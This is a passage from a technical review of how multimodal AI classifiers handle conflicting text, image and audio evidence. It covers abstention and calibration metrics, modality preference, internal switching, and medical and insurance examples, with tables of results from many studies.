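If "uncertain" counts as abstention, the tester plots the error rate against coverage, the share of claims given a definite verdict. The classifier has an error rate of 10% at 70% coverage. Labelling all 30 uncertain claims as fraud would add six errors and raise the error rate to 13% at full coverage. The classifier could therefore have given the group a fraud verdict at 0.8. Whether it should have depends on the costs of errors and review. If an error costs 1 and a human review that always finds the truth costs *r*, a verdict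 at 0.8 has an expected cost of 0.2, so review is worthwhile only if *r* is below 0.2. This calculation doesn't use the stated 0.95.

The figure of 0.8 is imprecise because it comes from only 30 claims, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.63 to 0.90. It is also an average, and could combine 15 nearly certain frauds with 15 claims that each have a 0.6 probability of being fraudulent. The figure depends on the base rate of fraud as well. An "uncertain" verdict was four times as common among fraudulent claims as among genuine ones, so where 5% of claims are fraudulent, a claim with that verdict has only a 0.17 probability of being fraudulent.

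Treating "uncertain" as its own class requires someone to decide which claims belong in it. An assessor who has not seen the investigators' findings reads the evidence the classifier received and marks the claims that the evidence cannot settle. If the assessor marks 12 of the 30 claims that the classifier called "uncertain", those verdicts are 40% accurate, and a confidence of 0.95 is 55 percentage points too high.

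Such a test must also include claims that the evidence does settle, or a classifier that always returns "uncertain" will get full marks. Aggarwal had set a target of 42 for the percentage of right actions minus the percentage of wrong ones. On the final test, where three quarters of the questions were unanswerable, always declining would have scored 50. Aggarwal therefore relied on Youden's *J*:

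*J* = P(decline | unanswerable) − P(decline | answerable).

This is zero for a model that always declines and for one that never does.

The tester can instead remove "uncertain" from the options and require a probability of fraud. Giving 0.5 to all 30 claims produces a Brier score of 0.25, and giving them all 0.8 lowers it to 0.16. This method penalises needless hedging, and the tester doesn't have to judge which claims are undecidable. However, a probability alone again doesn't show whether the evidence conflicts or is lacking.

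### One word, different meanings on web pages

*How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (Ji and Kim, 2025) tested six models on 19,131 phishing pages and 243 harmless ones, giving them each page's address, code and screenshot. The models could answer "phishing", "benign" or "uncertain". Llama almost never chose "uncertain". The last column below, calculated from the other two, gives the chance that a page judged "uncertain" is harmless if phishing and harmless pages are equally common.

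| Model | "Uncertain" on phishing pages (%) | "Uncertain" on harmless pages (%) | Chance that an "uncertain" page is harmless (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.2 | 22.2 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.7 | 4.5 | 40 |
| Qwen | 29.6 | 30.9 | 51 |
| Janus | 73.1 | 50.6 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 0.3 | 43.2 | 99 |

When GPT-4.1 answered "uncertain", that was fairly good evidence that the page was harmless. The same answer from Qwen was almost no evidence either way. Gemini's figure comes from only 11 harmless pages, so it may not differ from 50%. A tester therefore can't assume that "uncertain" means the same thing from different models. The mix of phishing and harmless pages matters just as much. In Ji and Kim's own data, 95% of GPT-4.1's "uncertain" pages were phishing, because the dataset had 79 phishing pages for every harmless one.

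GPT-4.1's accuracy on harmless pages also depends on how "uncertain" is scored. It is 75% if "uncertain" counts as an error and 96% if pages with that verdict are left out.

To find out why models were uncertain, Ji and Kim had Gemini sort the models' explanations into categories. All 54 of GPT-4.1's explanations for harmless pages cited insufficient information, and 43 also cited a mismatch between parts of the evidence. Some of these mismatches may have been artificial, because the software had shortened the page code to fit the prompt. Ji and Kim note that the missing elements could make the code appear to contradict the rest of the page. Missing evidence can therefore look like conflicting evidence, and readers can't tell from the label "uncertain" alone when this has happened.

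### Abstaining too often and too seldom

Al Nazi and colleagues' benchmark can reveal both when a model answers but should abstain and when it abstains but should answer. For each case, two annotators identified what each modality showed, then checked whether one answer option had more support than any other. Abstention was correct if none did. A third annotator settled disagreements. The table shows abstention rates on the synthetic half of the benchmark, by the number of modalities replaced. The last column shows the average distance from the human rates.

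| Model | None replaced (%) | One (%) | Two (%) | Three (%) | Mean distance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 97.6 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 20.0 | 59.6 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 7.5 | 18.2 | 43.8 | 81.4 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.0, reasoning step by step | 3.2 | 5.4 | 24.2 | 50.8 | 20 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 14.9 | 22 |

Gemini 2.0 and VideoLLaMA2 are about equally far from the human rates, but Gemini 2.0 declined many questions it could have answered, while VideoLLaMA2 answered nearly everything. Step-by-step reasoning slightly improved Gemini 2.0's average, but its abstentions fell by 31 points on the cases where abstention was almost always correct. That is probably worse for a classifier whose mistakes have serious consequences. Unneeded abstentions and unwarranted answers should therefore be counted separately.

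Whether a model abstains too often depends partly on the answer options. When two modalities are replaced, the video, audio and text usually show three different things, so there is no majority. The question can still be answered from the unaltered modality if the options include its answer and leave out the other two. Otherwise, abstaining may be reasonable. When Al Nazi and colleagues removed the options for two Qwen models, accuracy fell by 25 points when the evidence matched and by over 60 points when two modalities were replaced.

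Tahermazandarani and colleagues' medical test can detect when a model picks an answer but should have chosen "insufficient information", but not when it chooses "insufficient information" too often. A model that always chose "insufficient information" would have scored 100% on the version with the correct option removed, and the ordinary version did not offer that choice.

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" (%) | Wrong answer with confidence above 0.8 (%) |
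|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8 | 42.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5 | 19.2 | 18.6 |
| Llama 3 | 15.6 | 82.8 |

GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o but gave fewer than half as many confident wrong answers, because it often reported lower confidence in its choice. GPT-4o would rank higher on abstention rate alone, but someone who reviewed every verdict with confidence below 0.8 would be safer with GPT-5. The wording of the abstention option may also have discouraged abstention, since only the correct option was missing and "none of these" would have been a fairer choice. Tahermazandarani and colleagues attribute the low abstention rates to training on tasks that nearly always have an answer, but their test can't separate the effect of training from the effect of the wording.

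### Fabricated evidence and hedged answers

Aggarwal tested whether evidence that looks authoritative discourages models from declining to answer. Twelve models received a panel of market figures and questions such as whether the price of Bitcoin would be higher in 30 days. They could give a probability (counted as commitment), search the web for information up to the present, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal fabricated evidence by replacing figures with those of the same asset on another date.

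| Panel | Commitment (%) |
|---|---|
| A few real figures | 24.5 |
| Full panel, all real | 37.6 |
| Full panel, six technical indicators fabricated | 38.3 |
| Full panel, every figure fabricated | 36.8 |

The fuller panel raised commitment by 12 to 14 points whether or not its figures were true. Three Claude models accounted for most of the increase. Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, went from 4% with the short panel to 63% with the real full panel and 71% with the fabricated indicators. Three other models committed almost every time with any panel, and four never did, though one of those four mostly produced unreadable output. In a related test, the models never declined a question that could be answered from the panel, such as whether a listed indicator was above a given value, and 99.9% of their answers were correct, so confusion about the panels alone does not explain the results.

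When the models committed to an answer, they usually had little confidence in it. In an earlier experiment with share prices, the commitment rate rose from 6.5% with no data to 54.0% with a full panel, but only 7.5% of responses to the full panel gave a probability at least 15 points away from 50%. An answer such as "higher, 54%" is an error if declining is the only correct response, but it is nearly right as a probability for something close to a coin flip. The models' probabilities were still slightly worse than always answering 50%, with a Brier score of 0.281 against 0.250. The panels made the models much more likely to answer but only a little more confident, so a study that recorded only one of these effects would be misleading.

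No evidence available at the time could have answered these questions, whereas in fraud detection a further document can often settle an insurance claim.

### An output format without "uncertain"

A clearer format replaces the label "uncertain" with the information that the label leaves out. The two claims below are invented and come from a set in which half of all claims are fraudulent.

| Field | Claim with contradictory evidence | Claim with little evidence |
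|---|---|---|
| Probability of fraud | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Probability of genuine | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Conflict | yes: photograph and statement disagree | no |
| Missing evidence | none noted | no legible photograph |

The software that receives this output, not the model, then decides which claims to send to a person, using a threshold based on the costs of errors and reviews. The tester can check every field. Comparing the probabilities with outcomes shows whether they are calibrated, and running each modality alone shows whether the conflict flag is right, including on cases where the modalities agree. To check the last field, the tester can remove a decisive document and see whether the note mentions it.

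*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested part of this format. It asked models to check claims against evidence and label each one "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough evidence". The prompt described the "conflicting" label in detail and gave three examples. On 150 claims labelled as conflicting, a panel of three models still chose "supports" or "refutes" in 18.7% of cases, and four models tested individually did so in 21% to 48%. For the claim that face masks cause a lack of oxygen, the panel returned "refutes" with a confidence of 0.96, although the evidence included an exception for some patients with lung disease.

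Offering a conflict label is therefore not enough, but asking about conflict separately may help. Xu later asked the models, in a fresh prompt, whether the evidence had two sides. The two models with valid results on this check identified the conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had earlier chosen a side. Aggarwal found a similar benefit from asking models to classify a question as knowable or unknowable before acting. This lowered commitment from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an equally long instruction to be thorough lowered it only to 47.6%. Both results support putting the conflict and missing-evidence fields before the probabilities.

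The format should also leave room for reasoning. Aggarwal's small trained models answered 89–99% of answerable questions correctly when the format had that room, and 46–78% of the same questions when it did not. This result may not apply to larger models.

None of these studies tested the complete format, with probabilities, a conflict flag and a note of missing evidence in one response, on conflicts between modalities or any other kind. The extra fields could make the probabilities more accurate, or a model could fill the fields in as mechanically as it fills in a confidence for "uncertain". To find out, a tester could run the same conflict set with both formats, send equal numbers of cases to human review, and compare the error rates on the rest.

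## Finding which modality decided the verdict

When a classifier is confidently wrong about conflicting evidence, the single-modality runs used to screen the test cases can help identify which modality misled it. They can do this only if the tester records each run's confidence as well as its label.

### Tracing a verdict to its source

Suppose an insurance file contains a photograph, a written statement and a recorded phone call, and the damage is at the front. The tester runs the classifier on each modality alone, on each pair and on all three together. The results below are invented.

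| Evidence in the prompt | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | front | 0.80 |
| Statement | rear | 0.95 |
| Phone call | rear | 0.60 |
| All three | rear | 0.94 |
| All except the photograph | rear | 0.97 |
| All except the statement | front | 0.70 |
| All except the phone call | rear | 0.93 |

The combined verdict agrees with both the statement and the call, so agreement alone can't show which of them decided it. In the last two rows, removing the call changes almost nothing, whereas removing the statement changes the verdict to "front", so the statement was decisive. The photograph had little influence, since adding it to the other two lowered the confidence only from 0.97 to 0.94. If the sources were independent, the prior odds even and the single-modality runs calibrated, it should have lowered the confidence to 0.88.

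The preference measure used for conflicts without a known answer can also be calculated for three modalities over a whole test set. *Beyond Text-Dominance* (2026) calculates a version for text, image and audio, called the modality selection rate. If each modality supports a different answer, a model with no preference would score one third on each. The rate doesn't account for confidence, so a verdict with 0.51 confidence counts as much as one with 0.99.

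Confidence can also flag individual cases. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) reports that errors are strongly associated with combined confidence being lower than confidence from at least one modality alone. The evidence comes from conventional classifiers on four datasets of human actions, so it may not carry over to language models. A drop in confidence is also the correct response to many conflicts. In the insurance claim, confidence dropped too little, from 0.95 with the statement alone to 0.94 with all the evidence.

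### Relative uncertainty and the balance point

When text and image conflict, a model may follow the text because it has a general bias toward text or because that particular image was hard for it to interpret. Zhang and colleagues designed a test to separate these explanations.

The main dataset has 400 groups of questions about the colour of a shape. Each group has 14 images that support the same colour but are progressively harder to read. The easiest shows the shape alone, and the hardest shows it very small among 70 others, most of which overlap it. Each group also has three texts that support a different colour. The first states the colour directly. The second says that the shape matches a pentagon and that the pentagon is blue. The third and hardest compares the shape to a real-world object, such as a butterfly, so the model has to supply the colour itself.

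To measure how hard a model found each image or text, Zhang and colleagues ran the model on it alone and calculated the entropy of the answer token:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*y*) log *p*(*y*),

where the sum runs over every token *y* in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. With natural logarithms, a 0.9 to 0.1 split between two colours has an entropy of 0.33, and an even split has 0.69. Entropy rose with the designed difficulty in both modalities. For LLaVA-1.6-7B, it went from about 0.25 on the easiest images to over 1.5 on the hardest.

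The relative uncertainty of a case compares the two entropies:

Δ*H* = 2 × (*H*(text) − *H*(image)) / (*H*(text) + *H*(image)).

The score runs from −2 to 2 and is negative when the model is more certain about the text. Entropies of 0.2 for the text and 0.6 for the image give −1.

Zhang and colleagues tested six open models from the LLaVA and Qwen families, using only cases that a model answered as intended from each modality alone. In all six, the share of verdicts that followed the text fell steadily as the text became harder relative to the image. The models differed in where this share crossed 50%, a point that Zhang and colleagues call the balance point and use to measure a model's own preference. It was near or above zero for the LLaVA models but below zero for the Qwen models, which means the text had to be easier than the image before the Qwen models followed it half the time.

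Ranking models by balance point can reverse a ranking based on how often each model follows the image. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often than Qwen2.5-VL, but Qwen2.5-VL had the lower balance point and therefore the stronger preference for images. Qwen2-VL's count was higher because it was better at reading these particular images, so the image was the easier source in more of its cases.

Pan and colleagues found the same dependence on difficulty when they blurred the images in their own conflicting examples. The table shows the results for a Qwen3 model.

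| Blur | Correct from the image alone (%) | Image's answer in a conflict (%) | Text's answer in a conflict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 47.3 | 42.2 |
| Light | 84.1 | 40.0 | 49.3 |
| Medium | 77.4 | 14.1 | 74.0 |
| Heavy | 65.1 | 3.2 | 84.7 |

When the images were heavily blurred, the model could still answer about two thirds of the questions from the image alone, but it almost never gave the image's answer when the text disagreed. A tester who checks only whether the model can read the images would miss most of this change.

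Relative uncertainty is limited because it depends only on the ratio of the two entropies. Entropies of 0.02 and 0.06 also give −1, even though the model is nearly certain about both sources. Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this by splitting the cases into halves with low and high total entropy. The steady fall appeared in both halves, but the balance points moved closer to zero in the high-entropy half.

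They describe the preference as inherent and stable, which seems too strong. The balance points they reported varied considerably between datasets, and Lee and colleagues found that reversing the order of the inputs can reverse a model's preference. It is safer to treat the balance point as specific to one model and one kind of material, and to estimate it from cases like those the classifier will handle.

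### Switching between answers inside the model

Zhang and colleagues also used the logit lens to examine what happens inside the models when the image and text conflict. A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, and the logit lens applies the final output step to an earlier layer to see which answer ranks highest there. They counted a switch whenever the top answer changed from the image's to the text's or back, ignoring any unrelated tokens in between.

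Zhang and colleagues called a case ambiguous if its relative uncertainty was within 0.5 of the model's balance point, and clear otherwise. LLaVA-1.6-7B switched 1.43 times on average in ambiguous cases and 0.71 times in clear ones. The other models also switched more in ambiguous cases. As a control, they used texts about a different shape, such as "The triangle is blue" for a question about a square. LLaVA-1.5-7B switched only 0.35 times with these texts, so adding a sentence that mentions another colour does not account for most of the switching.

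Zhang and colleagues chart the difference between the raw scores of the two answers at each layer, but they do not report the combined verdict's confidence or calibration. They also did not test whether a model that wavers internally might give a less confident verdict.

Evidence from text-only models suggests that internal uncertainty can disappear before the output, so the final probability doesn't reveal it. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined answers that ended with a probability of at least 0.95. The eventual answer became and remained the most probable only in about the last 15% of the layers. Until then, the models spread their probability over many tokens.

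However, some of the competition can survive. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026), models inferred a rule from examples in the prompt. When none of the examples were corrupted, the later layers gave the correct rule a probability of 0.53 and the wrong rule zero. With one corrupted example, the probabilities were 0.39 and 0.22. A tester with access to an open multimodal model could settle the question for that model by comparing the overconfidence gap in cases with many switches to the gap in cases with few.

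### Strong evidence or a heavy weight

*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* measures how strongly a combined verdict leans towards one answer as well as which answer it favours. The study used 2,765 conflicts between an image and a text, blurred the images and replaced words in the texts to varying degrees, and tested four small open models. It then tried to predict each combined result by adding the log-odds shifts from the single-modality runs, as in the earlier check on a single case, but with a weight *w* for each modality:

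combined log-odds = *w*(text) × text evidence + *w*(image) × image evidence + prior.

The researchers fitted the weights on cases with at most one damaged modality, then tested them on new questions with both modalities damaged. The weighted sum explained 69–86% of the variance, depending on the model. The plain sum, in which both weights are 1, explained 48–72%, and a rule that follows the more confident modality explained 45–61%. The models therefore seem to combine evidence from both modalities rather than use only one.

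This separates two reasons the model may follow the text. The text may provide stronger evidence, or the model may give text more weight. The table shows average results for Qwen3.5-4B on undamaged inputs, each given as a shift in log-odds towards the modality's own answer.

| Questions about | Text evidence | Image evidence | Text after weighting | Image after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned documents | 4.4 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
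| Everyday photographs | 6.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Real-world scenes | 4.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

Qwen3.5 gave the text only 56–68% of the weight it gave the image, but the text contributed more in the last two rows because it was much stronger evidence. The texts stated their answers outright, whereas the model had to interpret the images. A verdict that follows the text therefore does not prove a bias towards text.

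The weights also bear on overconfidence. In these case-by-case fits, the weights were below 1 for both modalities in every model, so the combined preferences were less extreme than a plain sum would predict. For the everyday photographs, the plain sum of the average shifts gives the text's answer a probability of 0.95 against the image's, while the weighted sum gives 0.55.

That finding needs some caution, because noise in the single-modality measurements can lower fitted weights. Fitting the averages for each level of damage instead gave higher weights, some of them above 1. The log-odds also compare only two candidate answers, neither of which the study treats as correct, so the results can't show whether the verdicts were calibrated. A tester can use the weighted sum to predict a verdict's confidence, but the plain sum is still the standard for judging whether that confidence is justified.

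### Modality sabotage

A single modality can do particular damage when the model is confident about it and wrong. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *When One Modality Sabotages the Others*, call this modality sabotage and measure it in emotion recognition. They used three datasets of recorded speech: MER, MELD (from a television sitcom) and IEMOCAP (pairs of actors facing each other).

Speech-recognition software first transcribed the words in each clip, while an audio model described features such as pitch and loudness in text and a vision model did the same for the face and posture. The audio and vision models had instructions not to name an emotion. A language model then read the material four times, once for each modality and once for all three together. In each reading, it listed possible emotions with scores from 1 to 100. The system added the scores for each emotion to choose a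 combined label.

Potential sabotage occurs when a reader's top label is wrong and that label's score is at least 0.70 of the total of all the scores the reader gave. It becomes successful sabotage when the combined label is the same wrong label. In the invented example below, the speaker is sad.

| Reader | Score for "sad" | Score for "angry" | Share of top label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 60 | 0 | 1.00 |
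| Sound | 0 | 90 | 1.00 |
| Picture | 50 | 40 | 0.56 |
| All three together | 40 | 70 | 0.64 |
| Total | 150 | 200 | 0.57 |

The sound reader meets both definitions. The reader with all three modalities is also wrong, but its share is below the threshold.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that successful sabotage does not prove causation, because several readers may support the same wrong label. They therefore focus on potential sabotage, which they treat as an upper bound. A tester can check whether the error depended on a particular reader by recalculating the totals without it. Without the sound reader, "sad" leads by 150 to 110, so the error depended on that reader. Without the joint reader, "angry" still leads by 130 to 110.

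This shows what decided the vote, but not what decides the verdict when the model receives all the evidence in one prompt. To diagnose a single-prompt classifier, the tester should compare each reader's label with the classifier's verdict, then run the prompt again without the suspected modality.

In the tests with GPT-5-nano, the sound reader was most often the saboteur, and the words contributed most to correct labels. The next table compares the reader that received all three descriptions in one call with the combined vote of all four readers.

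| Dataset and model | Single call, top choice right | Combined vote, top choice right | Combined vote, right label in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| MER, GPT-5-nano | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| MER, GPT-4o-mini | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.85 |
| MELD, GPT-5-nano | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| MELD, GPT-4o-mini | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| IEMOCAP, GPT-5-nano | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| IEMOCAP, GPT-4o-mini | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.72 |

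The vote clearly helped on MELD, hurt on MER and made little consistent difference on IEMOCAP. Double counting is one possible reason for the mixed results, since every description goes to both its own reader and the joint reader. Other systems with separate readers combine the readers' reports differently, so these results do not establish whether using separate readers helps.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the last column as a sign that the right answer is still among the vote's candidates even when its top choice is wrong. The evidence for this is weak. MELD has only seven emotion labels, so five different labels picked at random would include the right one 71% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also give no top-five figure for the single call, which might have done just as well.

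Each reader also rated the quality of its data, for example whether the transcript was noisy or the face was hidden. Multiplying the scores by these ratings changed top-choice accuracy by between −0.08 and +0.01, so the ratings were a poor guide to how much weight each reader deserved.

### Text that overrides medical images

Several medical studies have tested whether models follow the clinical note or the image. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, gave models chest X-rays and clinical text from 1,000 cases and asked them to label the X-rays as normal or abnormal. In some runs, the researchers replaced either the text or the image with that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis. Accuracy is measured against the original case's label.

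| Model | Original pair (%) | Text swapped (%) | Image swapped (%) | Text only (%) | Image only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83 | 18 | 82 | 83 | 67 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 17 | 82 | 83 | 68 |
| Qwen-2 VL | 81 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 50 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 78 | 20 | 78 | 78 | 50 |

The verdicts clearly followed the text. Restrepo and colleagues call this over-reliance, but the last two columns suggest another interpretation. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time from the text and 67% from the image, so if it could not detect that the text had been swapped, following the text was usually the better choice. Qwen-2 VL and LLaVA 1.5 did no better than chance on the images, so following the images offered little benefit.

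Confidence would be a better test. If GPT-5's two sources were independent and had those reliabilities in every case, the justified confidence would be about 0.91 when they agreed and 0.71 when they disagreed. A model that stayed at 0.91 when they disagreed would be overconfident, even if it was right to choose the text. Restrepo and colleagues measured accuracy and changes of verdict, but not confidence.

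In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) added misleading context to X-rays that a model had labelled correctly from the image alone. For each of 240 cases, a radiologist chose one plausible wrong finding and prepared or approved context that pointed to it. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, chose from 12 labels. The table gives averages across the models.

| Misleading context | Correct verdicts that became wrong (%) | New errors that matched the misleading finding (%) |
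|---|---|---|
| Preliminary note | 78.1 | 85.3 |
| Report on an earlier X-ray | 60.9 | 64.7 |
| Reason for the examination | 45.6 | 64.2 |
| Earlier X-ray from another patient | 35.7 | 18.0 |
| Arrow pointing to the wrong place | 61.7 | 16.5 |

The second column distinguishes a model that adopts the misleading finding from one that only becomes unstable. A misplaced arrow changed more verdicts than two of the three kinds of text, but the new errors were spread across labels other than the misleading finding. Of all the changed verdicts, 74.6% matched the misleading finding when the context was text and 17.6% when it was visual.

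Context that was not meant to mislead also turned an average of 28.8% of correct verdicts into errors, and even an arrow pointing to the right place did so in 42.4% of cases. A tester who added only misleading context would therefore wrongly attribute all the changed verdicts to the conflict.

The models were also poor at reading the X-rays, with image-only accuracy between 8% and 36%. Some of the correct starting verdicts must have been lucky guesses, which new context could easily change. However, the difference between text and visual context remained about 56 points among models with at least 20% accuracy. Lee and colleagues did not check whether the models could recognise the misleading finding in the visual material alone. The images may therefore have had less influence because they provided weaker evidence, as in the experiments with fitted weights.

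In a smaller study, *When Prompts Mislead*, Park and Park (2026) asked the specialist model FundusExpert-1B whether each of 100 retinal photographs showed a haemorrhage or drusen (yellow deposits). They outlined the abnormality in each photograph and added a short statement naming one of the two findings.

| Input | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Photograph | 58 |
| Photograph with outline | 75 |
| Outline and correct statement | 85 |
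| Outline and incorrect statement | 46 |
| Outline, incorrect statement and an instruction to describe the lesions step by step | 36 |

Because the model had only two options, every error in the last two rows agrees with the incorrect statement. Its answer matched the statement in 54% of cases, and in 64% when it first had to describe what it saw. With the step-by-step instruction, it identified only 4 of the 50 haemorrhages. But it was already wrong in 25% of cases with the outline alone, so adding the statement raised the error rate by a net 29 points, from 25% to 54%.

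Even a general description of haemorrhages, with no claim about the photograph, lowered the share of drusen cases the model identified from 82% to 72%, while a description of drusen raised it to 90%. Simply mentioning a label can make a model more likely to choose it. These results come from one small model, and Park and Park did not record its confidence.

In *MEDSYN*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and removed the text. They built multiple-choice questions from complex case reports, which combined a medical history and physical examination with evidence such as scans and microscope images. In 398 English cases, they either deleted the history and examination or replaced them with random tokens of the same length.

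| Model | All evidence (%) | Text removed (%) | Text replaced with random tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | 38.7 | 42.2 | 39.7 |
| Lingshu | 36.9 | 44.0 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.9 | 34.4 | 34.7 |

Lingshu answered 28 more questions correctly without the patient's history than with it. The random tokens also improved its accuracy, so the content of the history did more harm than its length. For Qwen2.5-VL, the gains were two or three questions and could easily be chance. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models rely too much on text that does little to distinguish the possible diagnoses.

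They also introduced evidence sensitivity, a measure that can detect an item's influence even when the verdict stays the same. It is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's answer probabilities with all the evidence and with one item removed. They calculated it twice for each item, once with the original image and once with an expert's written description of the image. If the models used both forms equally well, the two values would match.

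Findings rarely had the same influence in both forms, and many had a strong influence in one and almost none in the other. Chen and colleagues summarise the mismatch with a normalised squared difference, which is 0 for a perfect match and would be 1 for a model that ignored every image. The three models averaged between 0.93 and 0.98.

When written accounts replaced all the images, accuracy rose by more than 10 points in each of nine models, and GPT-5.2 went from 60.5% to 75.1%. Part of the apparent preference for text in these cases therefore comes from the models' difficulty in reading the images.

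## Finding what goes wrong in a single pass

Removing one modality at a time can show that the driver's statement decided the verdict on an insurance claim, but not why the photograph, which the model could read, barely lowered the confidence. In a single pass (one prompt, one response), the classifier has to read both the statement and the photograph and detect that they conflict, all while working out an answer. If it writes out its reasoning first, its confidence also has to reflect the evidence, not just that reasoning. A tester can check each of these steps separately.

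| Step | Test | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the conflict | Ask in a fresh prompt whether the photograph and the statement agree | The model reports the conflict there, but its original response ignores it |
| Reading and reasoning together | Have the model list what each item shows, then ask for the verdict | More verdicts are right than with one prompt |
| Writing out the reasoning | Compare the token probability after one chain of reasoning with the agreement among ten responses | The token probability is much higher |

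### Noticing the conflict

*Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning* measured how often models mention a contradiction without being asked. The researchers took 500 photographs, each with a question such as what a person is doing, and had GPT-4o write a description for each that supported a different answer. They also made pairs of contradictory descriptions and pairs of contradictory images. The model under test answered the question in its own words, and GPT-4o judged whether the response revealed a contradiction.

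Models recognised as many as 90% of contradictions within one modality and as few as 3% across two, though these extremes probably come from different models, because the largest fall the study reports is 65%. All three multimodal models did worse with a text and an image than with two texts or two images. They did about as well with two images as with two texts, so neither poor reading of images nor a large difference in relative uncertainty between the modalities can be the main cause. Models also did worse across languages. They noticed contradictions between two Chinese news paragraphs about as often as between two English ones, and up to five times as often as between an English and a Chinese one.

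The scoring may have favoured pairs of images, because a response that only described each image in turn would count as revealing a contradiction. A model may also notice a contradiction without mentioning it. The researchers therefore tried two more prompts, one that told the model to report any conflict and one that asked whether all the evidence would lead to the same answer. Both prompts led models to reveal contradictions more often, but the gap between contradictions within one modality and those across two remained.

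Models often fail to use a contradiction they can recognise. *MM-SystemOneBias* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed list of answers and write no reasoning. In 456 cases, it added a false claim about the image to the task and also asked the models about the same claim in a separate yes/no question. The models rejected 86.5% of the false claims when asked separately, yet they got 26.4% of the tasks wrong when the claim was in the prompt. The error rate was 21.5% where the model had rejected the claim and 55.0% where it had accepted it. Because the models rejected most of the claims, roughly 70% of the errors involved a claim the model could recognise as false. Telling the models to look at the image first lowered the overall error rate to 20.0%, mainly by reducing errors of this kind.

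*CAER* (2026) describes a similar gap in models that generate text. InternVL3-8B answered 70% of ordinary questions about a set of images correctly, but false premises in questions about the same images caused it to fail in 52% of cases.

Noticing a conflict doesn't guarantee a better answer either. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) asks models to locate photographs while injected text points to another place. GPT-4o-mini identified 32.8% of the conflicts and had a location score of 15.1, while Gemini 2.5 Flash identified only 14.2% but scored 38.3. A warning in the prompt raised Gemini's detection rate to 49.0% and lowered GPT-4o-mini's to 19.3%, and neither model improved on both measures. A tester should therefore record separately whether the response mentions the conflict and whether the verdict is right.

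### Unequal attention

*Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning* traces unnoticed conflicts to attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens when it produces the next one. Each token *j* has a weight *w_j* and contributes a vector *v_j*. With a text and an image in the prompt, the output of one attention unit is

*W* × (Σ over text tokens *w_j v_j* + Σ over image tokens *w_j v_j*),

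where *W* is a fixed matrix. In LLaVA-NeXT, the text part was larger on average than the image part. In Llama 3, the English part was larger than the Chinese part.

To test whether this imbalance causes the failures, the researchers added a constant ε to the attention scores of the weaker source, which multiplies its weights by exp(ε) before the software rescales all the weights to sum to 1. If image tokens have 20% of the weight, ε = 1 raises their share to about 40%. This increased conflict detection by up to 18 percentage points for text and images and up to 43 points for two languages. The text-and-image test used the prompt that asked directly about the conflict, so attention affected more than the model's willingness to mention it.

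A training experiment supports this explanation. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL on examples that each combined a text task with an unrelated image task. Although these examples contained no contradictions, training on them doubled how often the model detected conflicts. Training on the two kinds of task in separate examples had little effect.

Unequal attention is unlikely to be the whole cause, since an 18-point gain is much smaller than the largest gap. The researchers also caution that the average size of a contribution is only a proxy for its effect on the answer. *C³PO* (2026) found that in five of six combinations of model and task, the middle layers spread attention more evenly over text, audio and image for right answers than for wrong ones. This held for tasks with and without a conflict, so concentrated attention may be a sign of failure in general.

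### Reading and reasoning in one prompt

In *Compose and Fuse*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) separated reading evidence from reasoning about it. They gave four open models simple facts such as "Erin is friendly" as written text, synthetic speech or a small labelled diagram. Written rules, such as "Friendly person is purple", linked the facts to one of four answers. Each condition had 1,000 artificial cases, and the prompts encouraged step-by-step reasoning.

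In the contradictory condition, each modality supported a different answer, and the fourth option was wrong. The table compares the models' choices in this condition with their accuracy when only one modality contained a fact.

| Model | Correct from image / speech / text alone (%) | Followed image / speech / text in a conflict (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 79.4 / 75.0 / 95.9 | 49.0 / 14.9 / 33.7 |
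| Qwen2.5-Omni | 96.3 / 94.4 / 98.0 | 17.2 / 44.6 / 37.6 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 89.4 / 89.6 / 95.0 | 22.6 / 27.2 / 49.0 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 58.8 / 60.2 / 96.6 | 31.9 / 19.1 / 46.1 |

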